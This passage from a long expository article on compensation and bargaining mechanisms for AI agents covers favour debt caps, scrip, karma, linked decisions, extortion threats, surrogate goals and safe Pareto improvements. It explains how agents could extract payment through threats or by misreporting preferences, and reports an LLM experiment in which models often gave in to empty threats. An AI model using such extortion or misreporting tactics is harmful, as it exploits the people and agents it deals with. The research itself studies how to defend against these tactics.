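"I will make it up to you" identifies only who is owed, so the traffic agent can't tell what the promise is worth. Suppose the traffic agent loses 3 credits' worth of traffic flow if the gate closes, and the flood agent promises to help with road repairs later. If the city needs repairs after half of all storms and the flood agent keeps its promise 95% of the time, the help must be worth more than 6.3 credits to cover the loss. The sample entry requires a probability of at least 0.95, but it is unclear whether that figure includes the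 chance that repairs are needed. If it does, help worth 3.2 credits would be enough.

The promise is easier to check if it describes a specific action. Anyone can see whether the crew spent 12 hours on the roads, but to judge whether the flood agent "supported" traffic, the city would have to estimate how long the delays would otherwise have been. The draft also allows repayment only while the flood agent stays above its own safety floors, so a second storm could suspend repayment.

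Enforcement is even harder because, after the storm, the flood agent has little reason to pay except to protect future deals. In *Barter Relationships*, Prendergast and Stole (2000) model repeated barter in which the only penalty for cheating is the end of the relationship. They find that trust can make up for a lack of money only when the parties trade often, and that unequal needs or bargaining power distort what they trade. The penalty is also weaker if a defaulter can get the same help elsewhere.

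A platform can remove the need for trust by taking the payment in advance. *EpochX* (2026) describes a marketplace for people and AI agents that locks the promised credits when someone posts a task. A platform can't collect a repair crew's future work in advance, but it could hold a deposit that the flood agent forfeits if the crew doesn't come next month.

### A model of traded favours

Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly. In each period, one of them, chosen at random, would benefit from a favour from the other. Each favour helps the recipient more than it burdens the giver, so their combined benefit is greatest if they grant every one. To stop the giving from becoming one-sided, they keep a running balance and refuse any favour that would leave either agent owing more than *k* favours.

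The balance can take 2*k* + 1 values, from *k* favours owed in one direction to *k* in the other, and moves one step up or down with equal probability. At either limit, the agents refuse the half of possible favours that would exceed the cap, and the balance stays the same when they do. In the long run, each value is equally common, because equal shares of time stay equal. Each value passes half its share to each neighbour and gets the same amount back, while a value at the limit keeps the half that would have exceeded the cap.

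The balance is therefore at one of its two limits 2/(2*k* + 1) of the time. The agents refuse half the favours that come up at a limit, so they refuse 1/(2*k* + 1) of all worthwhile favours. This is a third when *k* is 1 and about 9% when *k* is 5.

### Why the best debt cap is finite

A higher cap wastes fewer favours but makes default more tempting. Suppose a favour gives the recipient 2 units of value and takes 1 from the giver. Let *d* be the value today of one unit received at the next opportunity for a favour, so more patient agents have a higher *d*.

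An agent can default openly by refusing to return a favour, after which the other agent ends the relationship. If *d* is 0.75 and the cap is 1, an agent that returns its one favour is out of debt and can expect 1.09 from continuing, which is more than the 1 it gives up by returning the favour. With a cap of 2, an agent at its limit would still owe a favour after returning one. It could expect only 0.84 from continuing, so it does better to walk away. If *d* is at least 0.8, an agent in this example never does better by walking away, however high the cap.

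Even when agents are patient, the cap can only be so high if an agent can default without being detected. Suppose there are also periods in which neither agent can help, and only an agent that can help knows that it can. An agent that doesn't want to help can then pretend it is unable to. The other agent can't punish this, so the first agent loses only the claim to a future favour that helping would have earned. For it to help, that claim must be worth more than the 1 unit of payoff it gives up by helping.

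An extra claim can pay off in two ways. If the agent later reaches its debt limit, the claim gets it one more favour, worth 2. If the other agent reaches its debt limit first, the claim lets the agent stop giving one favour sooner, which saves 1. Let *F*(*m*) be the value of an extra claim to an agent that already has a net balance of *m* claims. Then

*F*(*m*) = *d* × [*F*(*m* − 1) + *F*(*m* + 1)] / 2,

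with *F*(*k*) = 1 and *F*(−*k* − 1) = 2 at the two ends. The temptation is greatest when the agent already holds *k* − 1 claims. It will then most likely get only the saving of 1, and get it later. The next table shows the value of this last claim when *d* is 0.99.

| Debt cap | Worthwhile favours refused | Value of the last claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.07 |
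| 4 | 11% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.98 |

The best cap is 4. With a cap of 5, an agent that already holds four claims would rather pretend it can't help than give up 1 for a claim worth 0.98. If *d* rises to 0.999, the best cap is 14 and the agents refuse only 3.4% of worthwhile favours. But for any *d* below 1, the last claim is worth less than 1 if the cap is high enough, because the agent is too unlikely ever to need it for another favour.

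Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, study this hidden version of the model, with "chips" in place of claims. They prove that, with a suitable number of chips, agents come arbitrarily close to granting every favour as they become more patient. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, finds that the best number of chips grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), where δ is the value today of one unit in the next period. Dividing 1 − δ by 100 therefore multiplies the best number of chips by about 10.

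### Exchange rates and forgiveness

Möbius introduced a version of this scheme in 2001. In his model, as Olszewski and Safronov describe it, chances to do favours arrive at random times, and cooperation breaks down once a player has issued a certain number of chips. Their own version is more efficient because a player with no chips left has to do only one favour before it can receive favours again.

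*Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) drops the rule that one favour always earns one favour in return. It lets the exchange rate depend on each player's current entitlement, and lets entitlements grow or shrink over time. Both changes allow considerably higher payoffs. In the best arrangements, the exchange rate for favours falls as a player's entitlement rises, and a disadvantaged player's position improves during periods without trade, so the players gradually forgive debts.

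Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, find that a debt that shrinks after quiet periods can do better than a simple exchange of favours. A quiet period doesn't show that the debtor is cheating, since the debtor may have had no chance to repay. Forgiving part of the debt lets both parties resume trading sooner. But if the debt shrinks too quickly, the debtor can wait for it to disappear.

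These results mostly concern two similar agents. Olszewski and Safronov show that simple chips can fail when agents differ in their costs or have more than two levels of need. A third agent adds the question of who owes the favour. If the gate closes, the flood agent gains 7 and the hospital agent gains 1, so perhaps each should owe the traffic agent something, but one-for-one chips can't represent debts of such different sizes. For more complicated cases, Olszewski and Safronov propose a separate scheme that uses chips to imitate the payments of the expected-externality rule.

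### Scrip and the danger of too much of it

A claim on one particular agent is useful only if that agent can help. Scrip, an artificial currency valid only within a group, lets an agent earn a unit by helping one member and spend it on help from another. This overcomes the mismatch of needs that made Kraus doubt barter, but the group must decide how much scrip to issue.

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) starts from a real case, a babysitting cooperative in Washington whose members paid each other in coupons. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, so nobody could earn any. The cooperative issued more, and members began to go out again. Eventually it issued so many that most couples felt rich and didn't want to babysit, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

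In the model, an agent that needs help pays one unit of scrip to a volunteer, chosen at random from those willing and able to help. Agents do about as well as they can with a threshold rule, volunteering only when they hold fewer than a certain number of units. When a request fails, it is usually because the agent making it has no scrip. If identical agents all stop volunteering at 10 units and hold 5 on average, their holdings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. One agent in 11 then has nothing, so about 9% of requests fail, the same share as under a debt cap of 5 in the favour model.

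If the average rose to 8 units and the threshold stayed at 10, fewer than 1% of agents would have nothing. But agents lower their thresholds when scrip is plentiful, since they would not spend another unit for a long time. Kash and colleagues prove that more scrip makes the system work better up to a critical average, above which the only equilibrium of this kind is one where nobody volunteers. In one example, the critical average was between 10.25 and 10.5 units per agent. The best amount is therefore just below the critical average, but a cautious designer would leave a margin.

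The margin matters because agents can shift the critical point even when the amount of scrip stays the same. In the same example, when a fifth of the agents each created one false identity to get chosen for work more often, the system crashed at 9.5 units, a level at which it had previously worked almost perfectly. Agents that always help for free have an effect similar to extra scrip. A few of them benefit everyone, but if there are enough of them, the other agents have no reason to earn scrip.

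The crash depends on fixed prices. If prices could rise, extra scrip would probably cause inflation instead, although Kash and colleagues warn that floating prices can bring speculation, booms and busts. A designer can also adjust a fixed price, since doubling it has the same effect as halving everyone's scrip. Kash and colleagues suggest letting newcomers join with no scrip, so that members gain nothing by leaving and returning under a new name. Loans would help agents that run out of scrip, but the designer would have to keep borrowers from abusing them.

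### Karma economies

Karma, the credit for repeated allocation introduced earlier, avoids both a fixed price and a growing money supply. Agents bid karma for a shared resource, the highest bidder pays, and the system redistributes the payment. Karma can't be bought or sold for money. Suppose the flood and traffic agents each hold 9 units of karma and want the repair crew on the same day. The flood agent bids 6 and the traffic agent bids 2. The flood agent wins and pays 6, which is split equally between the two agents, leaving the flood agent with 6 units and the traffic agent with 12. The traffic agent is now better placed to win the crew on a day when it needs the crew more.

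*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* describes agents as playing "against their future selves", because an agent that wins a trivial contest has less karma left for an urgent one. The paper cites a theorem by Hylland that shows why repetition matters. When agents make a single decision among three or more options without money, any rule that is efficient and always rewards honesty amounts to picking an agent at random and doing what it wants.

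US food banks already use a similar system. They bid for donated food with "shares", and the system redistributes the winners' payments at the end of each day. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that the idea can work in practice and reports the first controlled experiment on it.

Four hundred people, recruited online, took part in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and told each how much winning would be worth to them. In half of the groups, this was 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the rest, it was 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Everyone started with 9 units of karma. Some participants could bid any whole number up to what they had, while others could bid only half their karma or nothing.

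About 90% of participants did better than they would have on average if a coin toss had decided each round. Most of the others had stopped taking part. The median gain over a coin toss was about 11% in the first half of the experiment and 12% in the second. A perfect allocation would have gained 33% in the groups with frequent needs and 50% in the groups with rare, urgent ones. The theoretical equilibrium achieves more than 99% of what a perfect allocation would. People fell short of it mainly because they bid too much when little was at stake. Elokda and colleagues found no clear difference between the two ways of bidding, though there was weak evidence that the simpler one worked better when urgent needs were rare.

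The participants were inexperienced people who had ten seconds to place each bid, so software might do better. But they all faced the same odds of an urgent need, which made equal shares of karma an obvious choice.

*Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) applies the idea to artificial agents whose planned paths collide, using a formula instead of bids. Each agent multiplies its karma balance by a weight *τ* and adds the number of extra steps it would take if it replanned. The agent with the lower total has to replan. Suppose that replanning would add 4 steps for one agent and 5 for another, their balances are 3 and 0, and *τ* is 1. The totals are 7 and 5, so the second agent replans, although its detour is longer, and receives karma from the first. A higher *τ* shares the burden more evenly over time, but the agent with the longer detour has to replan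 more often. The formula also relies on honest reports, because an agent could avoid replanning by overstating its extra steps.

### Linking many decisions

Agents can also do without a circulating currency if they settle many similar decisions under a single budget, as Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed in 2007. Their mechanism compares the needs an agent reports over time with the known probabilities of those needs, and penalises an agent whose reports don't match.

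Suppose the flood and traffic agents share the repair crew for 40 weeks, and each has an urgent need, worth 5, in 20 of the weeks and an ordinary need, worth 1, in the other 20. Each agent gets 20 tokens and must spend one whenever it reports an urgent need. The crew goes to the agent that reports an urgent need, and a coin toss decides if both or neither do. If the traffic agent spends a token in an ordinary week, it will have one fewer for an urgent week. Each token improves its chance of getting the crew by the same amount on average, so it does best to spend its tokens in the weeks when the crew is worth 5 to it. The token limit therefore discourages exaggeration without any payment between the agents.

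The budget rarely matches the number of urgent needs exactly. Over 40 weeks, that number will differ from 20 by about 2.5 on average, so even an agent that is as honest as possible must misreport about 6% of the time. Over 1,000 weeks, with 500 tokens, this falls to about 1.3%. Engelmann and Grimm tested a budget of 20 tokens over 40 periods with people in 2012, and the results came close to full efficiency.

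Elokda and colleagues point out that linking decisions requires exact knowledge of how often each agent has an urgent need, whereas karma can adapt through bidding. But when they simulated linked decisions with the wrong number of tokens, such as 12 instead of 25, the results were still better than those of the people who used karma. This comparison gives linking an advantage, because the simulated players followed the best honest strategy, while the people made mistakes.

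*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a more general method that starts from a payment rule designed for money. Each agent gets a budget of artificial currency proportional to its share and the number of rounds, and pays what the original rule would charge. Once an agent's budget is too small to cover the largest possible charge, the system treats all of that agent's later reports as zero. An agent that spends too much early therefore can't influence the allocation at the end. Elokda and colleagues see this as a general weakness of fixed budgets, along with the need to change strategy as the end approaches.

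Linked decisions replace compensation only if each agent gets its way on some of them. The traffic agent loses every time the floodgate closes, so a budget of tokens could make it report its losses honestly but would never compensate it for them. The city would have to link the gate to other decisions that the traffic agent can win, such as how to use the repair crew.

### Domination, hoarding and expiry

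A ledger makes domination visible but doesn't stop it. If the gate closes before ten storms and the traffic agent loses 3 each time, the ledger shows a debt of 30, which may never be paid. If the city caps the debt at 9, the traffic agent can refuse to close the gate from the fourth storm on. The cap protects the traffic agent from further losses but brings back deadlock unless the flood agent can pay. It works best when the agents' needs alternate, so that debts tend to shrink on their own.

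The opposite danger is that one agent saves up so much credit that it can dominate later decisions. A traffic agent with 30 units of karma could outbid a flood agent with 5 several times in a row, even when flooding is the more urgent problem. Hoarding can also do harm if the agent never spends its credit. Kash and colleagues show that agents that collect scrip for its own sake leave less for everyone else, so more requests fail. These hoarders also prevent a crash, because they are always willing to work for another unit. The designer can issue more scrip to make up for the shortage, but the system could end up with too much if the hoarders later started spending.

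The karma experiment dealt with hoarding by capping each balance at 18, twice the starting amount. A participant at the cap received no more redistributed karma, and the others shared it instead. Such a cap limits how long one agent can dominate. But an agent at the cap gets nothing for giving way, so it may as well bid for things it hardly needs.

Gradual expiry avoids this sudden loss of incentive. If credits lose 10% of their value each round, an agent that earns 1 credit per round and spends nothing can never hold more than 10, because at that point it loses as much as it earns. But a credit keeps only 35% of its value after ten rounds, so an agent with rare but urgent needs loses most of its compensation before it can use it.

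*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which agents divide a fixed budget among several items and can't save or transfer what is left. This prevents hoarding, but an agent that gives way today gains no claim on later decisions. How agents divide their budgets can show which items they care about most, but the rule provides no way to compensate the traffic agent after a storm.

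Some agents also need a resource more than others in every round, for reasons beyond their control. *Sustainable Heating with Karma*, a 2026 simulation study, models apartments that bid for heat, some of them colder because they face north. With equal redistribution, the colder apartments would keep running out of karma. The paper gives each apartment a different share of the redistributed karma, set so that, if all residents behave alike, each apartment gets back on average what it spends. This works because a simulation can estimate how much heat each apartment needs. However, the shares act as priority weights, so when needs are harder to measure, whoever sets the shares again decides whose objective counts for more.

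## Threats made to extract compensation

An agent that pays others to stop harming it may attract more harm, because others who learn that it pays can threaten it with harm they have no other reason to cause. The payments in earlier sections, by contrast, mostly covered losses that the recipient would otherwise have borne.

In Coase's cattle example, if the cattle-raiser isn't liable for crop damage, the farmer would pay up to $3 to avoid a third steer. A cattle-raiser with no use for a third steer could therefore threaten to buy one unless the farmer pays him. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the farmer could make a similar threat. Suppose planting a bare field would cost the farmer $11 and yield a crop worth $10, of which the herd would destroy $3 worth. The farmer would lose $1 by planting, but the cattle-raiser would owe $3 in damages, so the farmer could demand money to leave the field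 bare.

Economists debating Coase's argument used the word "extortion" for threatening harm in order to be paid not to cause it. A rancher might threaten to buy another steer, or a farmer to plant a field that cattle would trample, only to be paid not to. If the victim pays, the threat isn't carried out, so the agents may still take the efficient action. The waste comes from the resources they use to prepare threats and from the threats they carry out when talks fail.

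### How a threat sets the price

The Nash bargaining solution originally took the fallback, the outcome if talks fail, as given. In 1953, Nash extended his model so that each agent first chooses a threat, the action it will take if talks fail. The two threats determine the fallback, and the agents then bargain over improvements on it. Nash assumed that agents must carry out their threats if they reach no agreement.

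Let *M* be the largest total the agents can reach, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. With transferable utility, they split the gain equally, so agent 1 gets

*d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Agent 1 can't change *M*, so it picks the threat that makes *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible. Lowering *d*₂ by one credit helps it as much as raising *d*₁ by one. Agent 2 tries to make the same difference small, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game, which has a definite value if both agents play as well as they can.

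*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) calls this division of the best joint total the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Agent 1 gets half the total, plus its value in a zero-sum game where its payoff is half of its original payoff minus agent 2's. Agent 2 gets the rest. The paper shows that the major earlier solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, all give this division for two agents with complete information and transferable utility.

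Suppose agent 1 earns 2 credits from running its machine quietly and 1 from running it noisily. The noise would cut agent 2's income from 6 to 0. The table splits these payoffs into a team part, the average of the two agents' payoffs, and a competitive part, half the difference between them.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team part, for each | Competitive part, for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
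| Run quietly | 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Run noisily | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best team result is 4, and the best competitive result for agent 1 is 0.5. The coco value is the sum, 4.5, for agent 1 and the difference, 3.5, for agent 2. The machine runs quietly, and agent 2 pays agent 1 2.5 credits not to make noise, even though agent 1 would also lose by making it. If the fallback were to run the machine quietly, agent 2 would pay nothing.

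In a case like this, an agent can extract a payment of (*h* − *c*)/2 by making a threat that would cost the victim *h* and the threatener *c* to carry out. This gives agent 1 a reason to make its machine louder, even if it never intends to run it that way. If building the noisy version cost 2 credits, agent 1 would still end 0.5 credits ahead, but the agents' combined total would fall from 8 to 6. Agent 2 would spend up to 2.5 credits on soundproofing whose only use was to counter the threat.

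The same formula can produce ordinary compensation. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives this example:

| | Second plays Left | Second plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Up | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First plays Down | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The agents' combined payoff is largest, at 680, when the first chooses Down and the second chooses Left. If talks fail, each agent's best threat leads to Down and Right, with payoffs of 300 and 100. Splitting the gain of 280 equally gives them 440 and 240, so the first agent pays the second 160 for choosing Left. Neither agent has to hurt itself to carry out its threat here, because Down and Right is a Nash equilibrium that the agents would choose even if they expected no payment.

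### The axiom that rewards new harms

Kalai and Kalai also justify the coco value with five axioms, which only this solution satisfies. In substance, they are:

- The agents reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs adds the same constant to its share.
- An agent that does better than the other in every outcome does not receive the smaller share.
- Adding an action that only repeats or mixes existing ones changes nothing.
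- Gaining a new action never reduces an agent's share.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Diffractor argues for dropping the seemingly harmless requirement that an extra option never make a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time, which leaves the driver worse off.

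The noisy machine shows what the axiom does in the proof. Suppose the machine could only run noisily, through no fault of agent 1. Agent 2 would gladly press a button that raised agent 1's payoff from 1 to 4.5 and its own from 0 to 3.5. Now suppose agent 1 could also run the machine quietly. Under the axiom, agent 1 must still get at least 4.5. But agent 2 no longer has the same reason to be generous, because agent 1 can avoid the noise and earn more by doing so. Diffractor argues that being willing to pay someone who can't avoid causing harm doesn't mean paying someone who has other options.

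A threat can extract more compensation when it harms more agents. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) extends the theory to many agents by considering every division into two opposing teams, each trying to maximise its own total minus the other's. Suppose the noise would also cut a third agent's income from 6 to 0. A Shapley-style average over these contests gives agent 1 about 5.67 credits. Using the same machine, it collects 1.83 from each neighbour, more in total than it could get from one.

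### Fixing a harmless fallback

Diffractor instead allows only fallbacks that the agents would choose if negotiations broke down. Each agent's fallback action must be its best response to the other's, so the fallback is an equilibrium. Agent 1 would run its machine quietly, so agent 2 would pay nothing. In the game with Up and Down, the result stays at 440 and 240.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal assigns each agent an action and no agent gains by deviating alone. Programs can find these quickly, whereas finding Nash equilibria is computationally hard. But many games have several equilibria, and in Chicken each driver would want the fallback to be the equilibrium in which the other swerves. With three or more agents, it is also unclear what a group could get on its own, because that depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with one another or fight.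 Diffractor presents the proposal as an open question.

Replies to the post object that an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may choose to run the machine noisily whenever talks fail, because that policy makes others pay. If the agent can bind itself to the policy, it really would make the noise when talks fail, and a rule that assumes quiet operation is wrong about what would happen.

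Agents could also change or misreport their preferences before bargaining, and in the noise example a small change would bring a large reward. If agent 1 earned 1.9 credits by running noisily, the fallback would be to run quietly, and it would receive no payment. If it earned 2.1, the fallback would be to run noisily, and an equal split would give it a payment of 3.05. An owner could therefore collect more by training agent 1 to value noise slightly more than by making threats under the coco value.

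A city that sets the rules could reduce this incentive by compensating agent 1 only for its loss from running quietly. A false claim of 2.1 credits would then earn it 0.1. But an agent with a genuine reason to make noise would get no share of the gain from stopping.

### Refusing to pay, and commitments that collide

Agent 2 could also protect itself by committing never to pay in response to threats. If agent 1 learns of this before making its own commitment, it has no reason to threaten. The table shows what happens if agent 1 can commit to making noise unless agent 2 pays it 2.5 credits.

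| | Agent 2 commits to refusing | Agent 2 makes no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 commits to its threat | 1, 0 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Agent 1 makes no threat | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

Each agent does best if it commits first and the other sees the commitment in time. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the machine runs noisily and each does worse than it would have by giving way.

Refusing can still be worthwhile when agent 2 doesn't know whether the other agent is bluffing. Suppose some agents would carry out the threat however much it hurt them, and the rest are bluffing. Paying costs 2.5 credits, while refusing costs 6 only if the threat is real, so refusing costs less on average if fewer than about 42% of threats are real. Refusing also discourages future threats.

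The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, has a more general model of how agents can make incompatible commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides an interaction into two phases. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to part or all of the program it will use to make demands, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has settled on. It ends with compatible demands or with both agents taking their outside options, which may include conflict.

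An agent may gain by committing before the other has fixed its demands, but the other may have the same incentive. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but that need time to verify what the other has done. Both may have committed to 60% before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

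An agent that expects the other to back down when their demands clash has a reason to demand more. Both agents may therefore prefer to make their demands unconditional rather than promise to back down.

Closing an information channel can help an agent resist this pressure. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might make a large demand now, hoping she will see it and adjust. If he can tell she won't see it, he has less reason to make it. But Bob might close his own channel for the same reason, and then neither can react to the other.

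The model leaves out private information, third parties and partly credible commitments. It also covers only two agents at a time, so it doesn't explicitly represent the value of a reputation for refusing. But it doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which matters for threats. The worst outcome in the noise example occurs when both agents make commitments that are reasonable given what each expects the other to do.

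### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to reduce the harm from the threats that agents will sometimes make and carry out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a proposal that Baumann made in 2017. An agent's owner gives it an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, called a surrogate goal, so that others can threaten that goal instead of the owner's interests.

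In the noise example, running noisily costs agent 1 a credit. Agent 2's owner could make agent 2 care as much about agent 1 destroying one of its own credits as it does about the noise. The table shows the results for each owner.

| | Agent 1 threatens noise | Agent 1 threatens to burn a credit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 pays | 4.5, 3.5 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Agent 2 refuses and agent 1 carries out the threat | 1, 0 | 1, 6 |

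Agent 1 has the same chance of being paid and loses the same amount if agent 2 refuses. But if agent 1 carries out the new threat, agent 2's owner loses nothing. Unlike a commitment never to pay, the change doesn't harm the threatener, and agent 2's owner doesn't need to know how strong its bargaining position is. But the change does nothing to stop extortion, since agent 2 may still pay 2.5 credits.

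Agent 1 must believe that agent 2 will treat the two threats alike. Even then, agent 1 would be indifferent between them and might threaten noise. One remedy is to make the new threat slightly cheaper, so that agent 2 concedes to a threat to burn 0.95 credits as readily as to a threat of noise. Another is to make agent 2 somewhat less willing to pay to avoid noise, but this could backfire if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal.

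DiGiovanni also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. This is because once burned money has replaced noise, agent 2's owner no longer suffers when agent 2 refuses to pay, and may be tempted to make it refuse more often. Agent 1 would then lose more from failed threats and might not agree to switch.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of a model. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost.

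The researchers compared a simple instruction to adopt the surrogate goal with two alternatives, further training on example responses and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. In another version of the procedure, they trained the model to do the rewriting.

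Training and the three-step procedure brought the responses to the two kinds of threat close together, but the simple instruction did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5% in 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, compared with about 9% for training. The results for the oldest model, GPT-3.5, were less reliable because it often refused to do the rewriting.

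The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. No threatener chose between the two threats, so the experiment tested whether a target can respond as required, not whether a real threatener would switch. An incidental finding more relevant to extortion is that, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones. The researchers had to change the instructions to prevent this.

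### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

Suppose two agents would fight over a resource worth 10 credits, that fighting would cost each of them 3, and that the first would win 60% of the time. On average, the first would gain 3 credits and the second 1. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, they would gain 6 and 4 on average. Neither has to lower its demands during the talks, because the lottery replaces only the fight that would follow if the talks failed.

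This is safe only if the demands stay the same. An agent that expects to lose nothing if negotiation fails may ask for more. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other agrees to the improvement. The second requires it to make the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other would not agree. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected real conflict, meets the first condition but not the second. It is unclear which condition other agents would insist on.

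Agents may also prefer different improvements on fighting. The stronger agent might want a lottery that matches each side's true odds of winning a fight, while the weaker one might want a coin toss. If each accepted only its own proposal, they would still fight.

### Renegotiation between transparent programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. Each owner submits a program that inspects the other program before choosing an action, for example when the two have to schedule a meeting.

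| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each owner expects the other's program to give way, both may submit programs that accept only their owner's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place. Being able to read code doesn't prevent this, because each owner chooses a program without knowing what the other will submit.

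A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It first computes the result if both programs followed their original strategies. If that result is inefficient, each program names a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both of them as that result. The programs then pick an efficient outcome from the outcomes in both sets, or use their original strategies if the sets don't overlap. Naming several outcomes makes an overlap more likely, and each program can adjust its set to the other program.

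DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each agent has a reason to accept fallback outcomes that give the other no more than the other's lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for the second agent, which it gets by giving way and accepting slot 1. If the first agent will accept a fallback that also gives the second 1, the second gains nothing by holding out for the fallback instead of accepting slot 1. If both agents reason this way, each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 for both agents here. They could get 1 each, instead of 0, by meeting in slot 3.

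The result depends on several conditions:

- Both agents know all the payoffs.
- They can read each other's programs exactly and check how they would respond to other programs.
- The owners choose their programs independently.
- Each agent is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes to its set.
- An agent that would do equally well either way adds the outcomes.
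- The programs use the same rule to choose among the outcomes in both sets, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never makes the chosen outcome worse for anyone.

The condition about punishment is the weakest point. In the later research agenda, DiGiovanni says the 2024 procedure needs reworking because it offers the fallback outcome unconditionally, which "invites exploitation". An agent with a guaranteed fallback has little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder might fix this, but nobody had confirmed that it would work formally.

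The guarantee would also do little for a victim of extortion. Suppose agent 2 could pay agent 1 up to 6 credits. Running the machine quietly is efficient whatever the payment, so agent 2's worst efficient outcome is to pay all 6 and keep nothing. It also gets nothing if agent 1 carries out its threat to make noise. Agent 1's worst efficient outcome is 2, compared with 1 if it carries out the threat. Here the guarantee protects the threatener from the cost of its threat and leaves the victim no better off.

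### Telling an offer from a threat

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as an action that would harm the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. This suggests testing whether the agent would still take the harmful action if it knew that nobody could pay it to stop. Coase's confectioner would have run his machinery anyway, so a proposal to stop for a price would have been an offer. Agent 1 would otherwise have run its machine quietly, so its demand for 2.5 credits is a threat.

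An agent can pass this test by limiting its options in advance. If agent 1 gave up the ability to run quietly, it would earn 1 credit by making noise and nothing by switching the machine off, so noise would be its best choice even without a payment. Agent 2 would gain 6 if the machine stopped, so splitting the net gain of 5 equally would give agent 1 a payment of 3.5, more than the 2 it could have earned honestly. To catch this, the city would have to ask why agent 1 gave up the quiet option as well as whether the noise is now profitable.

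The test also counts ordinary hard bargaining as a threat. The hospital agent benefits when the floodgate closes, so its only reason to block the closure would be to get paid for consenting. A traffic agent that holds out after an adequate offer is also choosing an outcome it doesn't want in order to be paid more.

A narrower definition would count as threats only actions that leave the target worse off than the status quo. The hospital agent's veto would then be hard bargaining, while the noise would still be a threat. But agents can disagree about the status quo. In Coase's case, the confectioner had used his machinery for years before the doctor built a consulting room next to it. The confectioner could regard the noise as the status quo, while the doctor could regard a quiet room as the status quo.

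Some threats are useful. If one agent defaults in a profitable exchange of favours, the other can end the exchange. This hurts both agents, but the prospect of it gives both a reason to keep their promises. If an agent ignored every such threat, others would have less reason to trust it. An agent therefore has to distinguish penalties for breaking a deal from demands for payment, which is easier when the deal states the penalty in advance.

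## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. A training program then adjusts the agent so that it more often takes the actions that led to higher rewards.

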